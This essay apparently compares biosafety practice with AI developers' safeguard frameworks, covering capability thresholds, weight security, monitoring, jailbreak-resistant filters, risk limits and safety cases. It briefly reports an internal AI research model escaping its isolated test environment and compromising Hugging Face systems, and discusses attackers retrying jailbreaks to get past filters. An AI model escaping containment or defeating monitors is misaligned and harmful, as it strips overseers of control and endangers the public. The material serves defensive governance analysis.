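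The dispute also covered what to publish. Even the best laboratory containment cannot stop people elsewhere from using a published method. In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government recommended publishing the studies without the details that would let others repeat them. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and both appeared in full that year.

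### How anthrax left a BSL-3 laboratory

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent samples that might have contained live anthrax to laboratories with lower containment. The BSL-3 room had not failed; CDC (2014) traced the incident mainly to the lack of a written study plan reviewed by senior staff.

The laboratory was testing a quicker way to identify bacteria. To kill the anthrax samples, a scientist borrowed a chemical method that another group had used on *Brucella*, which does not form the hardy spores that make anthrax much harder to kill. The scientist took small portions after ten minutes of treatment, plated them, and saw no growth after 24 hours, although the other group's protocol called for waiting 48. The scientist then moved the rest of the material, which had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, to BSL-2 laboratories, where staff did not wear protection against inhaled anthrax.

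CDC discovered the problem by luck. The scientist meant to sterilise and discard the test plates after a day but had trouble opening the autoclave door, so the plates went back into the incubator. A week later a colleague saw anthrax growing on one. Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) reported that about 75 staff were under observation or taking antibiotics. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. When CDC repeated the 24-hour treatment on 50,000 spores, only four colonies grew, so the chemicals had probably killed nearly everything in the samples.

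The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. It then introduced checks for DNA samples, but staff did not apply them to the 2014 samples, which contained proteins. CDC also found that a harmless strain would have been enough for the experiment. The building was suitable for working with anthrax, but the procedure for taking material out of it was inadequate.

### When no level is enough

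The United States now refuses to fund some research at any biosafety level. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) covers experiments that make a microbe more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review any project that might meet this description before an agency funds it.

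The laboratory cannot win approval by offering better containment. Its risk plan has to explain how it will avoid the prohibited experiment. This is stricter than Asilomar, which postponed the worst experiments only until containment improved. However, the definition of what is banned still involves some balancing, because a footnote calls for weighing the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm.

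The policy also replaces lists of regulated microbes with a test based on consequences. A list misses new threats and may cover harmless work on a notorious microbe, but researchers can read it and tell whether it covers their work. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, worries that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the new rules. The feature also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

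Purely computational research remains eligible for funding, even if it involves designing new microbes, unless certain foreign institutions or people take part. The restrictions apply once someone plans to make the microbe. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government will monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

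### Where AI models differ from microbes

A laboratory that receives a vial of anthrax can look up how it infects people, what kills it and which precautions have worked, but the developer of a new AI model has to find out what the model can do. Its abilities can also grow after testing, as users give it new tools or find better ways to prompt it. Asilomar's rules could be relaxed safely because the *E. coli* strain that researchers studied one year was still in use the next, whereas a reassuring result about one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor.

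Biologists face a milder version of this problem as engineered microbes become more common. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement for the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar and asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point when researchers genetically modify the agent. AI developers therefore have more to learn from how biologists treat unfamiliar organisms than from the lists of familiar ones. The rule for relatives of BSL-4 agents carries over well. If an earlier model needed strong safeguards, its more capable successor should start with them too, and developers should remove them only if tests justify it.

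Containment is a worse fit. A BSL-4 laboratory exists to keep the microbe inside, whereas an AI company sells access to its model. The four levels mainly address biosafety, which guards against accidents, rather than biosecurity, which guards against theft and deliberate misuse. A filter that stops a customer from getting weapons advice is a biosecurity measure. The closest thing to a sealed room is the security around a model's weights, but even that comparison makes the AI company's containment look stronger than it is. Someone who steals a vial must keep the microbe alive and know how to grow it, while a thief can copy stolen weights perfectly as often as they like, much as anyone could copy a published method for making H5N1 spread.

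The two fields also differ in how well they can test a barrier. CDC could treat 50,000 spores and count the survivors, and the result will hold for similar spores next year. A developer can test its own filter against 50,000 known jailbreaks, but people will invent new ones to get around it. Biosafety also has decades of laboratory infections to learn from, though that record is less complete than it looks, since CDC would have missed its own incident if a door had opened properly. Biologists have no accident rate for an engineered pandemic, so they have to rely on judgement, much as AI developers do.

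The most difficult difference to overcome is that biologists can often remove the danger and keep the useful part, whereas an AI model's useful and dangerous abilities may be the same. CDC could have used a harmless strain of anthrax, and Asilomar's weakened bacteria still copied DNA. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) note in *Biosecurity Strategy* that models can outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. That skill helps a student rescue a failed vaccine experiment, and it could help someone making a weapon in the same way. A developer can try to leave out knowledge of particular pathogens, but it cannot easily leave out general laboratory skill without making the model worse for everyone.

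### What AI developers can still use

The most useful lesson from biosafety is to assign safeguards to each activity, as a laboratory does when it tests HIV at one level and grows it in bulk at another. Anthropic already does part of this by offering the public and vetted organisations different versions of one model. A model running unattended on the developer's own computers could also have its own set of safeguards. Each set should include practices as well as technology, because a company can install an excellent filter but have no rule about who may switch it off.

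Biologists also let one barrier compensate for another. For example, the Asilomar conference allowed weaker physical containment for bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. This works only if both barriers block the same route to harm. Better security for a model's weights does not stop a customer from getting dangerous help through the ordinary product, so it cannot justify a weaker filter on that product.

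The anthrax case suggests a further rule for moving a model from a guarded setting to a less guarded one. After the incident, CDC said that a laboratory sending material out of containment would have to prove in writing that the material was dead, and that the receiving laboratory would have to confirm this. Anthropic had no effective check of this kind when its filters failed to run on its contractors' platforms for almost a year. Before a new group of users logs in, a developer could require the team releasing the model to show that the filters work on the platform those users will use, and the team running the platform to test them again.

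## How do AI companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds?

AI developers write most of their rules before the model exists, when they don't yet know what it will be able to do, so they make the rules conditional. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put safeguards Y in place if a model turns out to have ability X, and to wait if Y is not ready. For example, a company might promise not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen until the model's filter withstands expert jailbreakers.

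The company also has to choose what it will delay until the safeguards are ready: training the model, using it internally, or releasing it to the public. Without a promise to wait, the commitment has little force, because the company can fall behind on the safeguards and carry on anyway.

### From one proposal to common practice

METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, and named it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who developed and pitched the idea with METR and later joined Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If company policy forbids training a more capable model until certain safeguards exist, the people who want to train it have a strong reason to build those safeguards. The conditional form also makes the policy easier to accept for people who doubt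 that dangerous models will arrive soon, because it would require little of them if they are right.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google published its version in May 2024. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with newer laws, OpenAI still acknowledges that it drew on METR's proposal.

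Governments took up the idea almost immediately. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government issued shortly before the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, recommended setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each, and being prepared to pause. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In an update for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework as part of its progress on these commitments.

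The Seoul text is about risk, but most companies responded by setting capability thresholds, so they still had to explain how much protection each capability requires.

### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

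In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the assistance against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as the industry improves. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the best chatbots on sale, a model that only matched them would count as giving no assistance.

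OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials, if the results need checking. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff identify the ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. Against malicious users, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

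The stage at which safeguards apply depends on the area:

- **High in biology and chemistry:** OpenAI requires security controls during development and misuse safeguards before external release.
- **High in cybersecurity:** It adds safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that can hack well might get past the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.
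- **High in self-improvement:** It requires only the security controls.
- **Critical in any area:** It halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. In 2025, OpenAI did not specify the safeguards for this threshold, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached it.

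The 2025 version also removed two lower grades, Low and Medium. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. Dropping that limit was less of a retreat than it sounds, because the limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, and OpenAI had come to see that scoring method as flawed. A model trained to refuse can do badly on a weapons test and still give good answers to someone with a working jailbreak. Assessing each safeguard separately is a better method, though it replaced a simple cut-off with a judgement about whether risk is "sufficiently" low.

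### The rewrite that OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August 2026 that the company "will evolve" the framework, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite already in progress. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December, so the April 2025 text is still the current version.

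The update has therefore come too late for its original purpose. On 1 September OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used essentially the 2025 wording of the threshold. In that announcement, the company described the safeguards it considered necessary, because the framework specified none.

OpenAI's later publications suggest what a new framework might contain. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises safeguards by the stage a model has reached. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI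 relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

This fills a gap in policies that mainly restrict release. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI research model escaped an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a condition on release would not have applied to it.

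In August, OpenAI also introduced a different kind of trigger, based on comparison with an existing model. It began to require monitoring for every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can make this comparison fairly easily, whereas deciding whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help takes expert judgement. But the comparison does not identify the danger that the monitoring is meant to address. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which it could weigh against the protection gained.

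### Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its researchers trace how a model could contribute to severe harm and then identify the minimum capability it would need to do so.

A model reaches Google's biology level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's equivalent depends on what a novice could make with the model's help. Google's also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do, so it is partly a risk threshold. Two laboratories could therefore agree on a model's biology scores but disagree about whether it had reached Google's level.

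Google regularly runs tests designed to warn it before a model reaches a capability level. For misuse risks, staff then develop safeguards and a safety case, and a corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. This makes sense because such a model could do most of its work and damage without being released to customers. Google does not have to stop training when a model reaches the biology level. Before release, the main protection against misuse by outsiders is the security of the model's weights.

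### Grading security by the thief

A company has to protect a model's weights from the moment they exist, whatever it later decides about release. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker its defences should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
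| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or company insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading hacking organisation, such as a state agency, on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable such organisations on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

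Each security level comes with recommended measures, but it is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. A company can therefore match a level to a capability threshold by asking who would want the model and could use it. Google's 2025 framework recommended SL2 for its biology threshold, where it expects thieves with limited means. It recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, because such a model would attract governments. Anthropic also considers security roughly in line with SL4 necessary for models that automate research, and for models that help well-resourced teams develop new weapons.

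OpenAI's framework lists controls instead of using RAND's levels. These include multi-factor authentication, workload isolation and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. The framework also refers to general standards, including ISO 27001. An auditor can check that the controls exist, but the public can't tell from the list alone which attackers they would stop.

No company has yet matched a threshold with SL5 in practice because, according to a RAND assessment that Anthropic cites, SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. An if-then commitment that required SL5 would therefore amount to a ban on reaching the threshold until governments helped.

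### Anthropic: from fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into fixed sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a defined capability threshold, Anthropic was to move to the next set. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping the right safeguards would become clearer as models improved.

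In October 2024, Anthropic kept its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) but defined more of ASL-3 by outcome. Safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and staff had to explain in a report why the safeguards would do so. OpenAI's 2025 framework adopted similar reports. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks acceptable.

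In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic abandoned the plan to define the higher levels. Government action had been slow, and Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether models had crossed its thresholds. It also thought it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It could have written ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

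Since then Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, sets these out in a table with three columns. The row on known types of chemical and biological weapons contains the following:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The system can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers"; exemptions for trusted users; red-teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and threat intelligence; and security controls. Details may change, but protection must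 not weaken, and Anthropic will publish updates. It expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously but cannot guarantee this against attackers who adapt. | Make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using products or stealing weights. This will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour, or fast detection of and response to misuse, with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably defeat them. It will also probably require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software and updates. |

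The plan in this row covers products and stolen weights but does not restrict training. Another row covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, especially models that AI companies use heavily internally. For this row, Anthropic plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that all AI companies make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

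In the weapons row above, Anthropic's plan and its recommendation are similar, but they differ more in the row for new types of weapon. The threshold there is a model that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detection. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, probably with security near SL4. It seems to think these safeguards would be sufficient, but it has not promised to provide them.

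Anthropic makes separate commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour, and it publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must address any gap between its own measures and its recommendations. It also explains there why it believes the benefits of a model justify the risks of training or deploying it, a judgement it did not have to write down under fixed safety levels.

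Some of the new thresholds are quite precise, though the safeguards they require are not. One way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly the main cause. Anthropic gives the example of an industry that normally triples both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double that pace, the industry would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The safeguards for this threshold still depend on an argument that someone must judge convincing.

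### Checking a list and judging an argument

An outside auditor could check whether OpenAI uses multi-factor authentication by sampling staff accounts, and get a clear answer within days. Checking a "strong argument" that small teams cannot cause a catastrophe with a model would be much harder. The auditor would have to decide whether the company had missed a route to harm, whether its red-teamers were good enough, and how much doubt to accept. Another equally competent auditor might reach a different conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

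Lists of requirements also give engineers something definite to build. Anthropic credits the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous requests, and found that it could meet the standard at reasonable cost. A requirement to make a good case that safeguards are adequate may not have had the same effect, since staff can improve an argument by rewriting it, without improving the safeguards.

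But lists go out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing. Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every evaluation or training run in which models used tools. OpenAI widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, which began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

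The lists also tend to stop just before the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, and OpenAI had not defined its Critical safeguards when it published the framework. Both companies wrote detailed requirements only for levels they were close to reaching. This was understandable, because nobody could know in 2023 which controls would stop a model that did not yet exist. But it meant that a developer could be writing the standard with a finished model waiting for release, when the commercial pressure to set a low standard would be greatest.

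An argument can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but its value depends on how strong it has to be. Two companies could set very different limits on the remaining risk and each sincerely call their case strong. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argued in 2025 that the framework was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI does tell its staff to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework contains no pass marks that outsiders could use.

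*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, took a mixed view of the change. GovAI considered honesty about constraints better than promises that a company would not keep, and saw value in the new reports. But it was concerned that the reports rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

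Performance requirements avoid some of the weaknesses of both designs. OpenAI's research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and an auditor could time this whatever technology OpenAI uses. If its monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version can work similarly, since someone can run the same jailbreaks against the first and current versions and compare how many succeed.

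Even a good test of this kind measures protection only against known attacks. If jailbreakers improve, a new classifier as robust as the original may stop fewer of them than the original did at launch. A developer therefore still has to argue that its requirements together provide enough protection, including against new attacks. Before training a model likely to reach the next threshold, it could publish the measurable requirements for that threshold and the limit on remaining risk that its argument must show will be met. Critics could then check the requirements and dispute the risk limit before the company had a model to sell.

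## Can the required strength of safeguards be calculated?

Once someone sets a limit on the remaining risk, a developer can in principle calculate how strong its safeguards must be. Engineers in chemical plants and other hazardous industries have made this calculation for decades. They estimate how often an accident would happen with no protection, choose a rate that they or their regulator can tolerate, and divide the first figure by the second. The result is the factor by which safeguards must cut the risk, called the required risk reduction.

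IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, sorts that factor into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Picture a tank that bursts if the pressure inside gets too high, and a control system that should open a valve in time. What matters is the chance that the system fails on an occasion when the tank needs it. For protection that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the standard uses these bands:

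| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The standard sets hourly failure rates for systems that work more often or continuously. On either scale, the level depends on how far the unprotected risk exceeds the tolerable risk. A tank of lethal chemicals may need only SIL 1 if dangerous pressure is already very rare.

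### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a public AI model without safeguards would lead to one catastrophic attack every 50 years on average, and that society will tolerate one every 10,000 years. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200, so they may fail against at most 1 in 200 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That falls within SIL 2, but a system at the weak end of SIL 2 would reduce the risk only 100-fold and miss the target.

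The developer has a filter and a monitoring system, and each misses 5 per cent of dangerous attempts. If they fail independently, both miss the same attempt 1 time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), which lowers the risk to one catastrophe in 20,000 years, well within the limit.

But the two layers may have weaknesses in common, for instance because the developer trained both on the same examples of misuse. Suppose that 10 per cent of each layer's failures are shared, so that whatever defeats one also defeats the other:

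Shared failures: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.90 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.002

Total: about 0.007, or 1 in 142

The safeguards now reduce the risk only 142-fold, to one catastrophe in about 7,100 years, which misses the target. Shared failures make up a tenth of what each layer misses but about 70 per cent of what gets past both layers.

A third layer of the same quality would barely help if the shared failures defeated it too. The total would be 0.005 + 0.045³, a 196-fold reduction, which still falls just short. Halving the shared portion of failures to 5 per cent, with only two layers, gives a 210-fold reduction. The developer therefore reduces risk more by making its layers different than by adding more of them. For example, a check on the user's identity probably shares fewer weaknesses with a filter than a second filter would.

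### Failures that someone is looking for

Engineers can measure how often valves of the same design stick, because the rate is fairly steady, but an attacker searches for the cases in which a filter fails. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after two attempts, the chance is about 10 per cent. The share of requests a filter blocks is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects against a person. In the example above, the 5 per cent has to be the share of attackers who get through after all their retries.

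Engineers have a similar problem with software, which doesn't wear out. A programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so a failure rate measured in past use may not apply when conditions change. For such faults, IEC 61508 relies heavily on methods of design, testing and review, which become stricter at higher levels. An AI filter is more like software than a valve, so even IEC 61508, the standard that does most to quantify safety, would call for good practice as well as a calculated failure rate.

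### As low as reasonably practicable

A developer that meets a fixed limit has no duty under that limit to go further. British safety law adds that duty by requiring employers and operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that, before any accident, the mine's owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner did not have to take every physically possible precaution, but could leave one out only by showing that the money, time and trouble were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

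Regulators often combine this duty with fixed limits, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate.

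To see the difference from a fixed limit, suppose the developer in the invented example has cut the risk to one catastrophe in 20,000 years, and that each catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, an average of half a death a year. Another safeguard would cost £3 million a year and halve the risk again, saving a quarter of a death a year. If society is willing to pay £2 million to prevent a death, that benefit is worth £500,000 a year.

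The fixed limit does not require the new safeguard, because the developer already meets it. The safeguard also fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, since it costs six times what it is worth. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, ALARP obliges the developer to spend up to £5 million, so it must install the safeguard.

This tilt towards safety makes sense when the trade-off is between a company's money and other people's lives. But an AI filter also harms patients whose medicines arrive late because of it. A tenfold tilt would then mean accepting up to ten deaths from delayed research to prevent one death from an attack. A regulator could avoid this by applying the gross-disproportion test only to the developer's own money, computing power and staff time, and giving lives lost through delayed research the same weight as lives lost in attacks. Koessler and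 colleagues also note more general complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

### Choosing the limit

Fixed limits vary enormously, despite looking precise. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the rates that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people. These range from 1 in a million a year, for moving dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. If an unprotected AI model would cause such an accident every 50 years, the British limit would require a 20,000-fold reduction in risk and the Swiss limit a 2-billion-fold reduction. Only the British figure is within the range of SIL 4.

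Some of this variation reflects a particular dislike of large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. It allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 1,000 deaths only once in a billion years. A limit that kept expected deaths constant would allow the larger accident once in 10 million years. For AI, where the worst cases involve millions of deaths, the choice between these two kinds of limit could matter more than any detail of a filter.

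A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer that sets separate limits for biology, hacking and loss of control should likewise make each one stricter than its limit for the total. Risks also add up across companies, so if five developers each cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 years, the public faces one about every 2,000 years.

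Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators instead calculated how much benefit should justify one expected death, using aviation as the model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery, so the resulting limit might be too strict. Frontier developers have mostly avoided the question of how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines how large a harm must be to count as severe but does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable.

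Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without safeguards, a model scoring 40 on a biology test would cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 years, one scoring 60 once in 10,000 years, and one scoring 80 once in 50 years. If the risk threshold is one catastrophe per 10,000 years, the capability threshold is a score of 60, and safeguards must reduce the risk 200-fold by the time a model scores 80. Staff could then make most decisions from test scores, without estimating the risk of a catastrophe each time.

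Setting a risk limit in advance has several advantages over choosing capability thresholds directly. A company that picks its biology and hacking thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Having a limit already set also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable. And the company remains free to find cheaper safeguards that protect equally well.

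The main weakness is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. A company that must stay under a limit also has a motive to estimate low, and uncertain inputs make that easy. One remedy is to have different people estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the total. Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about releases and capability thresholds, but not to settle them.

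### What risk models have achieved

The most detailed public attempt to produce such estimates is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine types of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. It estimates the expected economic damage per year from each type by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

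A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes their general method. The researchers first estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past attacks and intelligence about criminal groups. They then ask how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them. This gives a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

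In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage. A model that could reliably solve every problem in the two tests would raise it significantly further. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse, and all four quantities contributed to the increase. A policy that considers only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss part of the risk, because AI may also lead to more attacks or more damaging ones.

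The numbers themselves are much less reliable. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human checked for implausible answers. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also diverged more as the test problems got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the humans and were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

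Multiplying four uncertain quantities gives a wide range of results. Suppose each could be three times higher or lower than its best estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product could be about nine times higher or lower. If the best estimate of the required risk reduction were 200, the true figure could then be anywhere from 22 to 1,800, which spans SIL 1 to SIL 3. Correlated errors, such as a shared tendency to underestimate AI, would widen the range further.

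### How a safety case argues that safeguards suffice

A developer that wants to rely on such estimates has to connect them to evidence about its own safeguards, which is the purpose of a safety case. For misuse, the top claim might be that offering a model to the public will add less than one catastrophic attack in 10,000 years. The developer breaks this into smaller claims that it can test or at least defend. The invented example can show how these claims fit together.

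The first step is a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and where the AI model would help them. Suppose experts judge that 100 people a year seriously try to cause a biological catastrophe, and tests of the AI model without safeguards suggest that its full help would add 1 in 5,000 to each person's chance of success. If all of them had that help, they would cause an average of one extra catastrophe every 50 years. To meet the limit, safeguards must let no more than 1 in 200 of them get that help, which is an average of one person every two years.

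Next the developer estimates how much effort an attack takes. Red-teamers try to defeat the complete system, and the developer records the time and skill they need to get help with the whole process rather than one harmless-looking step. Suppose they need about 100 hours, and the developer judges that 2 of the 100 attackers have the necessary skill and patience. If monitoring catches three-quarters of such attackers before they have learned enough, one still gets through every two years on average.

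The residual risk is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The safeguards meet the limit, but with no margin for error.

The most fragile claim is that only 2 in 100 attackers will get past the filter, because it depends on a guess about people the red-teamers have never met. It also assumes that every attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If someone posts one online and it works for a week each year, about two more attackers can use it without any effort. Even if monitoring still catches three-quarters of them, the residual risk roughly doubles. If the developer fixes the weakness within a day, the risk rises by only about 14 per cent. A good case therefore needs evidence of how quickly the developer responds as well as how robust the filter is. It must also cover other routes to the model, such as stolen weights or an unfiltered contractor platform.

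Safety cases are well established in other hazardous industries, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the versions AI alignment researchers have proposed have significant limitations compared with established methods.

### Evidence from Constitutional Classifiers

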